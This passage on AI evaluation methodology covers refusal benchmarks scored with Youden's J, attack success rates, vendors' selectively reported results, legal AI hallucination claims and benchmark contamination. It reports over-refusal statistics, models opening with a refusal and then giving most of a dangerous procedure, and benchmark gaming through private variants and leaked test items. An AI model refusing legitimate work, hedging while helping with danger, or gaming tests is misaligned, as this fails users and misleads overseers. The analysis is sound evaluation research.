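Youden's J, which the previous section used to describe graders, can also describe how well a model separates requests it should refuse from those it should answer:

J = refusal rate on should-refuse prompts − refusal rate on benign prompts.

A model that makes no mistakes has a J of 1, while a model that refuses either everything or nothing has a J of 0.

Weidener and colleagues calculate J in two ways, using either the 15 positive-control prompts or the dual-use prompts from the matched triples as the should-refuse prompts. The table shows both values for a selection of models.

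| Model | All 141 prompts refused | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | Positive control refused | J, positive control | J, dual-use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 100% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% | 0.42 | 0.30 |
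| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 20.7% | 4.3% | 42.1% | 10.7% | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 0.92 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Grok 4.20 has the highest J by either method, but it ranks only seventh by overall refusal rate. It refused every positive-control prompt and only 3% of the benign ones. The six models ranked above it refused between 32% and 92% of the benign prompts, and these mistaken refusals raised their overall rates.

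An increase in the overall refusal rate can be mistaken for an improvement in safety. The rate rose from 75.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 90.9% for Opus 4.7, but Opus 4.6 already refused all the dual-use prompts, so the increase came entirely from benign and borderline ones. Of the 23 prompts that only Opus 4.7 usually refused, 21 were benign. J fell from 0.67 to 0.23.

The two versions of J can give very different results. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 0.92 with the positive control, close to the top, but only 0.13 with the dual-use prompts. Weidener and colleagues prefer the dual-use version because it compares matched prompts and is a harder test. However, it counts refusing a dual-use prompt as correct, although these prompts retain a legitimate research purpose. Few people would dispute that a model should refuse the positive-control prompts, but those aren't matched to the benign ones, so a model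 could tell them apart by their openly harmful wording.

The choice depends on whether a model should help with legitimate research on dangerous pathogens. If it should, Gemini's willingness to answer most dual-use prompts is not a fault. The study's data can't settle this, and Weidener and colleagues say that separating justified refusals from over-refusals on the borderline prompts would require expert judgements.

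Readers also need to check which version a ranking uses, because the study's main results use the dual-use version, while Weidener and colleagues' live leaderboard ranks models by the positive-control version. The leaderboard has also added newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, which refused 57% of benign prompts and has a J of 0.43. Two of the three grading models had changed by then, so comparisons with the original results are less reliable.

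J also gives equal weight to both kinds of mistake, so a model that refuses every dangerous prompt and a third of benign ones has the same J (0.67) as a model that refuses two-thirds of dangerous prompts and no benign ones. A public chatbot might need the first, while a laboratory that vets its users might prefer the second. It is therefore best to publish both refusal rates alongside J.

### Models that help while hedging

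J works well when every response is either a clear refusal or a full answer. Suppose instead that a model answers benign prompts normally but begins every reply to a dangerous prompt with "I can't help with that," then gives most of the procedure anyway.

To grade the positive control, Weidener and colleagues searched the first 600 characters of each response for refusal phrases. Suppose a model opened its response to every dangerous prompt with a refusal phrase but then gave substantial help, and answered every harmless prompt without such a phrase. Phrase matching would give this model a perfect J of 1, while a grader that counted substantial help as compliance would give it a J of 0. This is a real risk with phrase matching, although the method agreed with the study's main graders on 97.3% of a sample of 150 prompts from the main benchmark. The four disagreements were the opposite error,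 in which phrase matching missed hedged refusals.

Gemini 3.1 Pro shows how common hedging can be. The main graders labelled its responses to dual-use prompts as follows:

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Full compliance | 16.2% |
| Partial compliance | 64.3% |
| Indirect refusal | 10.6% |
| Direct refusal | 6.4% |
| Non-responsive | 2.6% |

Gemini's refusal rate is 17.0% if partial compliance counts as compliance, but 81.3%, almost the same as Grok's, if it counts as refusal. The effect of this change on J would depend on how often Gemini also partially complies with benign prompts. If it did so 20% of the time, J would rise from 0.13 to about 0.58. If it did so as often as on dual-use prompts, J would stay at 0.13, because partial compliance would be unrelated to risk.

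Neither way of counting shows whether the responses were dangerous. Partial compliance could mean a complete procedure with a disclaimer, or harmless general information with the risky steps left out. Nine of the 18 leading models in the study refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts and partly complied with at least 10% of them. Weidener and colleagues plan a separate study of what these responses contain. Until someone has examined them, a low J for a model that hedges is a reason to read its responses but doesn't prove that the model is unsafe.

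### The other RefusalBench

A separate benchmark has the same name but tests a different behaviour. In *RefusalBench*, presented at the computational linguistics conference EACL, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) test whether a model declines to answer a question when the documents it has been given are flawed. They call this refusal, but it is closer to abstention. A score described only as a "RefusalBench result" could come from either benchmark.

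Muhamed and colleagues start with questions that can be answered from a document, then use language models to alter the question or the document in one of 176 ways. For example, one original question asks when the East India Company took control of India. The altered version asks only about "the company", and its document mentions both the British and the Dutch East India Companies. The model being tested should say that the question is ambiguous.

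The alterations introduce six kinds of flaw:

- ambiguity
- contradictions
- missing information
- false premises
- the wrong level of detail
- requests for opinions or predictions that the facts can't support

Each kind comes at three intensities. A competent model should still be able to answer the low-intensity items, so they work as a negative control for excessive caution. The model should decline the medium- and high-intensity items.

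The original questions provide a baseline. For the single-document test, Muhamed and colleagues used 100 questions that all the leading models they tested had answered correctly in their original form. If one of these models fails an altered question, it is therefore unlikely that the original was too hard. The baseline would be stronger if they had rerun the original questions alongside the altered ones, because a model can get a question right once and wrong the next time. The baseline also doesn't cover the small models in the study, which may have failed some of the original questions.

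GPT-4o's results show why the low-intensity items matter. On the single-document test, it missed only 4.3% of the cases where it should have declined, which would look excellent on its own. But it also declined more than 60% of the questions it should have answered, so its J would be below 0.36.

The study's main score, refusal accuracy, requires a model to decline and to give the right reason. Claude Sonnet 4 did best on the single-document test, with 73.0%. On a harder version with several documents, its score fell to 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 47.4%.

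These scores make models look worse at declining than they are. On single-document questions that asked for the wrong level of detail, models declined about 94% of the time on average but gave the expected reason only 8% of the time. They usually said that information was missing, which is reasonable when, for example, a question asks for a city's average income and the document gives only two people's salaries. Either way, declining protects the user from a false answer. Models had a more serious problem on the multi-document test, where they answered 53% of the questions of this kind instead of declining.

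A human expert reviewed a sample of the altered items and approved 93.1% of the single-document ones and 88.3% of the multi-document ones, so some of the apparent failures may come from faulty items. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial flaws may not capture the messier problems in real documents. The altered items are better suited to finding which flaws a model misses than to estimating how often it will fail in use.

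### Equal numbers of attempts

Tests of attacks need to control for the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study that reported a success rate of 0.89 for its own attack on Llama 2 13B Chat and 0.31 for a rival attack. As described earlier, the study scored its own attack on the best of 392 responses and the rival on a single response, so much of the gap could come from the extra attempts.

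This doesn't mean that the rival attack was better. To find out, the researchers would have to give both methods the same number of attempts and choose the best response in the same way. The rival method had already produced 500 versions of each prompt, and Chouldechova and colleagues suggest using 392 of them.

An attack should also be compared with a no-attack baseline that gets the same number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this by sending each of Chu and colleagues' 160 prompts, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times. They counted a prompt as a success if any response complied.

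| Method | Attempts per prompt | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered prompts, original study | 1 | 0.31 |
| Unaltered prompts, repeated | 50 | 0.83 |
| Best attack, original study | About 50 | 0.88 |

The first figure happens to match the rival attack's 0.31, but it comes from a different model and study. The best attack seems to add 57 percentage points over the single-attempt baseline, but it adds only five over the repeated baseline. Most of the other attacks in the original study had success rates below 0.6 on this model, so simply repeating the prompts appears to have worked better.

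Chouldechova and colleagues caution that they used a different grader from the original study, so the 0.83 and 0.88 can't be compared directly. They expect the two graders to agree on most responses, but a small difference between them could remove or double the five-point gap. Such a difference is less likely to explain the much larger gap between repeated prompts and the weaker attacks.

The sampling settings also differed from the original baseline, so the number of attempts may not fully explain the rise from 0.31 to 0.83. Because some of the 160 prompts are harmless, 0.83 is useful only as a baseline for attacks on the same prompts, not as a measure of how often the model can be made to do something dangerous.

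Testers need to run the repeated baseline because they can't calculate it from the single-attempt rate. If every prompt had a 31% chance of success on each attempt, practically all would succeed at least once in 50 attempts. In the experiment, 17% of prompts never succeeded, which suggests that the chance of success varies widely between prompts. Two models with the same single-attempt rate could therefore have very different rates after 50 attempts.

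## Why self-selected test sets are weak evidence

Good controls can show that a test works, but not that the published result is typical. A test set is self-selected if the party making a claim could let the results influence which set it used or published. Readers usually can't rule this out when a vendor publishes a figure about its own product.

### The argument

A rate on a test set supports a claim about wider use only if the results had no influence on which prompts count, or if readers know how the selection worked and can correct for it. A vendor that tests its own system can see the results and then drop prompts, change the system prompt, redefine a refusal, or publish one test and not another. It can also take part in an outside comparison and withdraw before publication, as some legal vendors did in a study by Vals AI. Any of these choices can raise the reported rate, and readers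 who see only the final figure can't estimate by how much, so the wider claim is poorly supported even if it is true.

Selection can happen in good faith. An engineer who reads through a system's failures and removes the badly worded prompts will probably find more faults in the prompts the system failed on than in the ones it handled well, because nobody reread the others.

The definition of refusal and the system prompt can both have large effects on results, as the protein-design study by Weidener and colleagues showed. A vendor could therefore mislead readers by trying several combinations and reporting the most flattering one, even if it described its method accurately.

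Selection can also lower a score, as adversarial filtering does. But benchmark developers who filter this way usually publish the rule, so readers know which models it disadvantages.

### The best of 20 test sets

Suppose a system refuses 90% of harmful requests. Its vendor draws 20 sets of 100 prompts at random, runs the system on each, and publishes only the best result. The standard error for one set is 3 percentage points, so most results fall between 84% and 96%. On average, the published result will be about 95%.

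The chance that any one set produces 95 or more refusals is 5.76%. The chance that at least one of the 20 does is

1 − (1 − 0.0576)²⁰ ≈ 69%.

Suppose a model's true refusal rate is 90%, and someone tests it on 20 random sets of 100 prompts but publishes only the set with the most refusals. The published result would look sound because the prompts are a random sample and the grades are correct. But if that set has 96 refusals, its 95% Wilson interval runs from 90.2% to 98.4%, which excludes the true rate. A single set has 96 or more refusals only 2.4% of the time, but the best of 20 does so 38% of the time.

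The same figure is also much weaker evidence when it is the best of many. Suppose a buyer wants to know whether a system's true rate is 90% or 95%. On one test set fixed in advance, the system has a 62% chance of scoring at least 95% if its true rate is 95% and a 6% chance if it is 90%, so such a score is about 11 times as likely at the higher rate. If the vendor publishes the best score from 20 sets, a score of at least 95% is almost certain at the higher rate but has a 69% chance at the lower one, so it is only 1.4 times as likely at the higher rate.

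Running 20 tests does no harm if the vendor publishes all of them. Readers could then pool the 2,000 prompts and get an estimate with a standard error of about 0.7 points.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

A company can also test many versions of a model and publish only the best one's score. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where people enter a prompt, compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method, turns the votes into scores. A model with a 50-point lead over another is expected to win about 57% of the votes between them. The scores measure what users prefer, not refusal or accuracy, but selection affects them in the same way as it affects refusal and accuracy scores.

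*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena's records and found that some companies had tested many private variants without having to publish the scores of those they dropped. Between January and March 2025, Google tested 10 variants on the main leaderboard and Meta tested 27, just before it released Llama 4. In a simulation from the same paper, the best of 20 variants scored about 50 points higher than a model submitted without private testing.

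In a test on the real site, two identical copies of a model, Aya-Vision-8B, scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which operates the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It correctly pointed out that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the gap between them is within the expected noise. But a company exploits that noise when it publishes only the higher score. Each copy's score had a margin of roughly 21 points either way, so the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 21 points above its true level. LMArena's estimate of the effect was lower, at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, presumably because more votes reduce the noise.

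*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note by LMArena, also separates luck from real differences between variants. If one variant really is better, a benchmark should help its developer find it. The simulated 50 points include both effects, but only the part due to luck overstates the quality of the chosen variant.

That defence works only if the company releases the variant it tested. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena as saying Meta should have made it clearer that its "experimental" Llama 4 Maverick was a version customised to appeal to human voters. LMArena then added the downloadable version to its site as a separate entry.

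Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. They disagree about whether the testing policy was public and whether small developers had equal access, but they agree that publishing the best of many scores adds some upward bias. LMArena's estimate of 11 points is a useful minimum because LMArena had an incentive to report a smaller bias.

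Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (last updated in April 2026), still let companies test multiple private variants. But the site marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model has collected enough new votes after release. This is a good remedy for luck, because the new votes played no part in choosing the variant. A vendor of a refusal system could likewise choose a version using one set of prompts and report its rate on another set drawn afterwards.

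### Claims of "hallucination-free" legal research

A test of legal research tools shows that a vendor's claim can depend on the definition it chooses as well as the questions. The tools use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a legal database and give the documents they find to a language model, which writes an answer with citations. Vendors promoted this method as a remedy for invented cases.

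Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, collected the vendors' claims. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for Lexis+ AI. Casetext wrote that CoCounsel "does not make up facts". Thomson Reuters wrote of its Westlaw tool, "We avoid [hallucinations]", and credited its trusted content and internal checks. None of the companies published clear evidence for these claims.

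The companies also meant different things by "hallucination". One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to use it only for invented cases, statutes and regulations, while another defined it as responses that "sound plausible but are completely false". LexisNexis's promise was true only in the sense that its links led to real documents. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool would also meet that standard if it answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the Supreme Court's school desegregation case.

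The study used the broad definition of hallucination, which includes citations that don't support the claim. For example, when asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI named a real case that a different judge had decided. Under the narrow definition this is not a hallucination because the case exists, but a lawyer who relied on the answer would be badly misled.

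Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 questions in four groups:

| Group | Questions | Example of the subject matter |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | Legal doctrines and bar exam questions |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Disagreements between courts, overturned cases |
| False premise | 22 | A request for a case that makes absorbing sunlight theft |
| Factual recall | 30 | The author of a judicial opinion |

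Forty questions came word for word from existing sources, and the researchers wrote or adapted the rest. They pasted each question into the products by hand between March and May 2024, then read every answer and checked its citations. A labeller who had not seen the original labels graded a sample of 48 answers, and 85% of those grades matched the original labels.

The table below gives the results. An answer is accurate if it is correct and properly supported, and incomplete if it is a refusal or has no sources. The last column is calculated from the others and excludes incomplete answers.

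| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only practice guides, matched Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate because it so often failed to give a complete answer. Its complete answers were wrong about twice as often as those from Lexis+ AI. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more chances to contain an error. Dividing each product's hallucination rate by its average answer length removes most of the gap between Westlaw and Lexis+ AI.

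Chance alone can't explain the gap between the vendors' claims and the measured rates. With 202 questions, the 95% Wilson interval is about 12% to 23% for a rate of 17%, and about 27% to 40% for a rate of 33%.

For comparison, Magesh and colleagues gave the same questions to GPT-4 without a legal database, and it hallucinated more often than the legal products. *Rupp Pfalzgraf Cuts Motion Prep by 75% Using Lexis+ AI* (Blake, 2026) gives its rate as 43%. But the researchers told GPT-4 to cite cases and not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably caused more errors than a cautious prompt would have. The comparison shows that the products did better than a general chatbot that had to answer confidently from memory. To measure how much the database helped, the researchers would have needed to run the same system with and without it.

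### What preregistration does

Magesh and colleagues preregistered their study, meaning they publicly committed to their questions and analysis before seeing any results. This prevents researchers from dropping questions that give unwelcome answers and lets readers check for changes.

The researchers made small departures from the plan. They had already tried one of the 202 questions, about abortion law, before registering it. They also reworded some questions during testing to draw out more factual answers, as the registration allowed. They marked the reworded questions in their data and report that leaving them out makes little difference to the hallucination rates.

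Preregistration was especially useful for the Westlaw results. Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to its main Westlaw research tool, so the first version of the study, in May 2024, covered only Ask Practical Law AI. The researchers tested the Westlaw tool after Thomson Reuters objected publicly. Because they had fixed the questions in March, they couldn't have responded to the dispute by choosing questions that Westlaw would fail.

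Preregistration can't make a set of questions representative. A vendor could preregister 200 easy questions, or test its system privately and then register only the questions it passed. Preregistration also doesn't remove judgement from grading, which the researchers did themselves.

### Replies and criticisms

LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) describes fair criticism of the study's first version. That version compared LexisNexis's general research tool with a Thomson Reuters product built for a narrower purpose. It also quoted a Thomson Reuters executive's claim that retrieval cuts hallucinations "to nearly zero" without making clear that he meant the Westlaw tool, which the researchers had not tested.

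The two sides give different accounts of the delay. Magesh and colleagues write that Thomson Reuters provided access after they released their first results. Thomson Reuters' *AI on Trial* says the company pointed the researchers to the right product and provided access in the days before publication, when the researchers offered the company an advance copy. Either way, the company's control over access determined which of its products the first version could test.

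Greg Lambert, who works at a law firm, tried one of the study's published examples on the Westlaw tool. Ask Practical Law AI had accepted the false premise that Justice Ginsburg dissented from the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage decision, but the Westlaw tool corrected it. Although this suggested that the study had tested the wrong product, a single correct answer was weak evidence that the Westlaw tool was reliable, and the tool later hallucinated on a third of the preregistered questions.

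LexisNexis's chief product officer, Jeffrey Pfeifer, told LawNext that the company's own analysis indicated a much lower hallucination rate, but the report of his reply gives no figure. He also said that the study used a broader definition of hallucination than the company does and that LexisNexis had since released an improved version.

In a guest post published by Thomson Reuters, Mike Dahn, the company's head of Westlaw product management, replied that internal testing showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it". The company had tested the tool on hundreds of real legal questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a senior lawyer settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the study found more errors because it included types of question that the tool rarely or never receives.

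Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) compared Thomson Reuters' 90% accuracy figure with the study's 42%. The gap is smaller than it looks, because the study did not count incomplete answers as accurate and Thomson Reuters may have. The 10% of answers that the company considered inaccurate are more comparable with the study's 33% hallucination rate. Different questions or more lenient grading could explain the remaining difference, but Dahn's reply doesn't include the questions or the grading rules, so readers can't tell which.

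However, Dahn has a good point about the questions. Magesh and colleagues deliberately made them hard, and they state that their result is not an unbiased estimate of the hallucination rate across all legal queries. They wanted to test the vendors' claim that retrieval had solved the problem. The study tests that claim well, but a law firm can't use it to estimate how many of its own queries will go wrong.

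The results are also old, as the tests took place in spring 2024. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*, an article in an online legal journal, calls people who still use the study against vendors in 2026 "foolish and cringe", because legal tools have improved so much since then. Blake quoted the study's figures in November 2026 as the findings of a 2025 study, without mentioning when the tests took place. The study is now evidence only about what vendors claimed and sold at the time.

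LexisNexis has also changed its marketing. LLRX found that the company had retitled a 2024 blog post, replacing "Hallucination-Free" with "Trustworthy", and had removed the opening paragraph that repeated the original promise. People still disagree about how to define "hallucination". Dahn (2024), in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, prefers the term "errors" because people often use "hallucination" only for fabrications. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, argue that a test should check whether each important legal claim rests on authority that is current, applies in the right jurisdiction and supports the claim.

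### Objections

Vendors know which features customers use, which settings are realistic and where earlier versions failed. Outsiders can easily test the wrong product, as happened in the first version of the legal study. But vendors' knowledge also makes it easier for them to choose favourable questions. A vendor can help write the rules for choosing questions before testing begins, and then give up control over which results count.

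Real customer traffic is more representative than questions written by academics if the vendor samples it at random and keeps every question it draws. A random sample of Westlaw queries would have been a better guide to customers' experience than the 202 questions. But the sample can stop being representative when the vendor decides which queries count as normal use. Suppose 80% of queries are routine, and a tool answers 95% of those correctly but only 60% of the rest. Its accuracy on all traffic is 88%. If the vendor removes the unusual queries because the tool was "not designed for them", the figure rises to 95%.

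The questions users ask a tool also depend on what they already believe about it. Lawyers who learn that a product is bad at comparing courts will stop asking it to, and its measured accuracy will rise although the product hasn't changed. Magesh and colleagues similarly note that the mix of legal queries depends on marketing claims and assessments of reliability.

A larger test set helps against luck. If the true refusal rate is 90%, these are the results that a vendor can expect to publish:

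| Prompts in each set | One set | Best of 5 | Best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 93.4% | 95.2% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 91.1% | 91.7% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 90.3% | 90.6% |

With 10,000 prompts in each set, choosing the best of 20 sets hardly matters. But a larger set doesn't help if the vendor chooses which kinds of prompts to include. Suppose a system refuses 98% of harmful requests on six topics and 78% on four others, and all ten are equally common. Its true rate is 90%. A vendor that publishes only the six good topics will report about 98% however many prompts it uses. A larger set makes this wrong answer look more certain, because with 100,000 prompts the 95% confidence interval would run from 97.9% to 98.1%.

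A vendor can publish its test set and invite anyone to rerun it. Outsiders can then find grading errors, harmless prompts and missing topics, but rerunning the set can't undo the selection. If a system's true rate is 90% and the vendor publishes the best of 20 sets, on which the system scored 95%, an outsider will also get 95% as long as the system responds the same way each time. To expose the problem, the outsider would need new prompts drawn from the same population, or the results from the other 19 sets.

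### When selected examples are enough

A claim that something never happens is much easier to refute than a claim that it happens rarely. If a vendor states that its product never invents a case, one invented case proves the vendor wrong, however the tester chose the question. A deliberately hard test is ideal for refuting such a claim.

A hand-picked set of examples can't show how often a system fails. A system that fails on 10% of requests will succeed on about 900 of every 1,000, so its vendor could publish hundreds of successes without showing that failures are rare. A system that fails once in 1,000 requests will still produce about 1,000 failures in a million, so a critic could publish a long list of them without showing that failures are common.

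*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a public database of more than 2,000 court decisions worldwide involving material that AI fabricated. These cases refute any claim that AI tools in general never invent legal sources. But they can't be used to calculate a hallucination rate, because nobody has counted the filings that used AI without such errors, and they don't refute a claim about a product that none of the litigants used.

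A counterexample must also contradict what the vendor promised. Most errors Magesh and colleagues found in Lexis+ AI involved real documents, so they refute "hallucination-free" in the ordinary sense but not the narrow promise about links. Against the narrow promise, the researchers point to a separate report from 2024 that Lexis+ AI had cited cases decided in 2025.

A vendor that selects results will normally select in its own favour, so selection is unlikely to explain an unfavourable figure. Thomson Reuters's 90% figure is weak evidence that Westlaw was that accurate, but much better evidence that at least one answer in ten was inaccurate, since the company had little reason to overstate its errors. Even that error rate is hard to reconcile with the company's earlier statement that it avoided hallucinations.

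It isn't always obvious which results are unfavourable, though. A Stanford study found that LexisNexis's product had a 17% hallucination rate, which contradicted the company's advertising, but it also ranked the product above a competitor's. LexisNexis promoted that comparison on its website in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*.

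## Held-out test sets and leaked questions

An independent researcher can fix a test set in advance, publish every result, and still get a misleading score if the model has already been trained on the questions. A held-out set avoids this because its items were not used to build, train or tune the system. Contamination occurs when a model's training data contains test items or close copies of them. People use "held out" for several different properties, and a set can have most of them and still produce an inflated score.

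### Four properties of a held-out set

A set is unseen in training if its items are not in the training data, and unused in tuning if the developer did not use scores on it to make choices about the system. It can also be unpublished, newly written, or both. Each of these invented examples lacks exactly one of the four properties:

| Test set | Unseen in training | Unused in tuning | Unpublished | Newly written |
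|---|---|---|---|---|
| New questions that went online after the developer finished the model | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| New private questions that the developer used to choose between versions | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Old exam papers that nobody has put online | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| New private questions that entered the training data through an earlier test | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

To support a claim about refusal or hallucination, a test set needs to be unseen and unused. Keeping the questions secret or writing new ones can help achieve this. Whether a set is unseen also depends on the model, since a test that went online in April is new to a model that finished training in March but may not be new to one that finished in June.

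Even new, secret questions may be contaminated. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, sort contamination into five types by what prevents them, and argue that keeping a test private prevents only leaks of the items themselves. A model may also have trained on the documents behind the questions, on later news that gives away the answers, or on so many similar questions that it has learned the pattern. An agent may also find the answers during the test.

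*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tests models on Thai law with 1,670 cases built from real court decisions. A model receives the facts of a case and must give the verdict, the reasoning and the relevant laws. The researchers keep secret the 500 cases they use for ranking, but the courts' decisions are public, so a model may remember how a case ended. That would be contamination if the score is supposed to measure legal reasoning, but not if it is supposed to measure knowledge of Thai case law.

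Training too closely on a familiar kind of task is harder to detect. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reports how agents performed on 89 well-known programming tasks and on versions with changed requirements or starting code. On the changed versions, Kimi K3.1 Pro's pass rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The developers may have trained these models too closely on the familiar kind of task. But the changes may also have made the tasks harder, which would lower both scores by similar amounts.

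### How secrecy wears out

A private set can lose its value without anyone publishing a question, because every score reveals a little about the answers. Suppose a leaderboard holds the secret answers to 1,000 true-or-false questions, and a participant who knows nothing submits 100 sheets of random answers. Most sheets score within a few points of 50%. The participant reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, so that no sheet scores below 50%, and then takes the majority answer to each question. The combined sheet will score about 60% on average, although the participant would still average only 50% on new questions.

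The same thing can happen without any intention to cheat. A developer that keeps each change that raises its score on a private set, and drops each change that lowers it, will gradually fit the model to that set. Limiting the number of submissions and reporting scores less precisely both help. If the leaderboard rounded scores to the nearest five points, about nine in ten of the random sheets would show exactly 50%, and the participant would learn almost nothing from them.

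Testing a commercial model also means sending the questions to its provider's servers. In NitiBench+, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 drafted the test cases from the court decisions, and 13 commercial models then answered the secret ones. Models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI grade the replies, so the reference answers go to these companies' servers too. This doesn't show that any company trained on the material, and a provider's terms may forbid it, but outsiders can't check whether the provider follows them. Akarajaradwong and colleagues compare scores on public and secret cases only for 13 downloadable models that they ran on their own machines, so the comparison provides no evidence about the commercial models.

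Refusal prompts may be especially likely to enter later training data, because a developer's monitoring may flag harmful requests, and staff may then use the flagged conversations to train or test the next model. OpenAI already builds benchmarks from difficult examples in real use. An evaluator's secret prompts could end up in such a benchmark without anyone knowing they came from a test. Running a downloadable model locally avoids this problem.

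### Memorised answers and recognised prompts

Contamination of a factual test usually means that the model has learned the answers, which can happen even if its training data contains no exact copies of the test items. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on reworded test items raised a fairly small model to GPT-4's level. Filters that search for matching strings of words missed the rewordings.

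Factual tests are supposed to measure what a model has learned, so knowing a fact is not in itself contamination. Cheng and colleagues required every answer in FACTS Parametric to appear in Wikipedia so that models would probably have seen it in training. A model that learned a boxer's record from Wikipedia has the knowledge that the test measures. Contamination occurs when the model learns the record from a leaked copy of the test, because it may then answer correctly while knowing little about other boxers.

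A leak can raise accuracy without changing the hallucination rate, which AA-Omniscience defines as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. Suppose a model gets 40% of questions right and 30% wrong, and abstains on the other 30%. If it then memorises the answers to a random fifth of the questions, accuracy rises to 52%, and wrong answers and abstentions each fall to 24%. The hallucination rate stays at 50%, so someone tracking only that rate would not notice the leak. None of the 12-point gain in accuracy would carry over to new questions.

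A model trained on a refusal prompt learns to recognise that prompt and decline, since there is no answer to memorise. Suppose a model refuses 80% of new harmful requests, but half the prompts in a test suite were in its safety training and it always refuses those. It will score 90% on the suite. The developer may have had good reasons to train on those prompts, but they no longer measure how the model handles unfamiliar ones. Contamination can also lower an over-refusal rate. A model could learn to answer XSTest's question about killing a Python process and still refuse a new question about killing weeds.

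Leaked refusal prompts are hard to detect from a model's replies, because a safe model would also refuse harmful requests it had never seen. A correct answer to a very obscure question, by contrast, may make a tester suspicious. The most direct check is to write new prompts that cover the same harms at similar difficulty, and compare refusal rates on the two sets.

OpenAI used a related check for GPT-6 Astra by holding out the source of the prompts. In the fixed attack tests described earlier, half of the prompts came from a held-out attacker. OpenAI also ran a further test with attackers it describes as quite different from those in training. Astra did better against these attackers than earlier models did, which is evidence that its resistance is not limited to the attacks it was trained on. For the fixed tests, the difference in refusal rate between the two halves is more informative than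 the combined rate, which can hide a weakness against unfamiliar attacks.

### The November 2026 leakage study

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* checked whether four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as chatbots, would reproduce whole test items. The researchers showed each model several solved examples from a benchmark and one new question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. They then compared the extra text with the other questions in the same test set, which they had not shown the model.

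An item counted as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question together with any answer options or accompanying text and the reference answer. Capitalization and spacing could differ, but paraphrases did not count. One model, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, reproduced 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems. In one HumanEval problem it even reproduced the original typo "examble", which is very hard to explain unless the test was in the training data.

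A strict rule misses many leaks. ERNIE's match rate was only 6.1% on HumanEval+, which largely reuses HumanEval's problems with different reference solutions. The model had plainly seen the problems, but it wrote out HumanEval's original solutions. The rule can also produce false matches when test items resemble each other. WinoGrande consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, so a model can sometimes produce one from the other. All four models had match rates of 13% to 14% on it, and the researchers did not treat those matches as signs of a leak for this reason.

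To measure the effect on scores, they counted every leaked item as wrong and kept the total number of items the same.

| Base model | Average score on 20 benchmarks | Average with leaked items scored zero | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 | 16.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 | 5.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 | 1.5 |

ERNIE goes from first place to last. But the 16.6 points are the most that the detected leaks could have added, because scoring an item zero assumes that the model would have got it wrong without the leak. The published figures make it possible to work out how ERNIE did on the items that it did not reproduce:

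| Benchmark | Items leaked | Right on leaked items | Right on other items |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 99% | 97% |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 80.1% | 92% | 86% |

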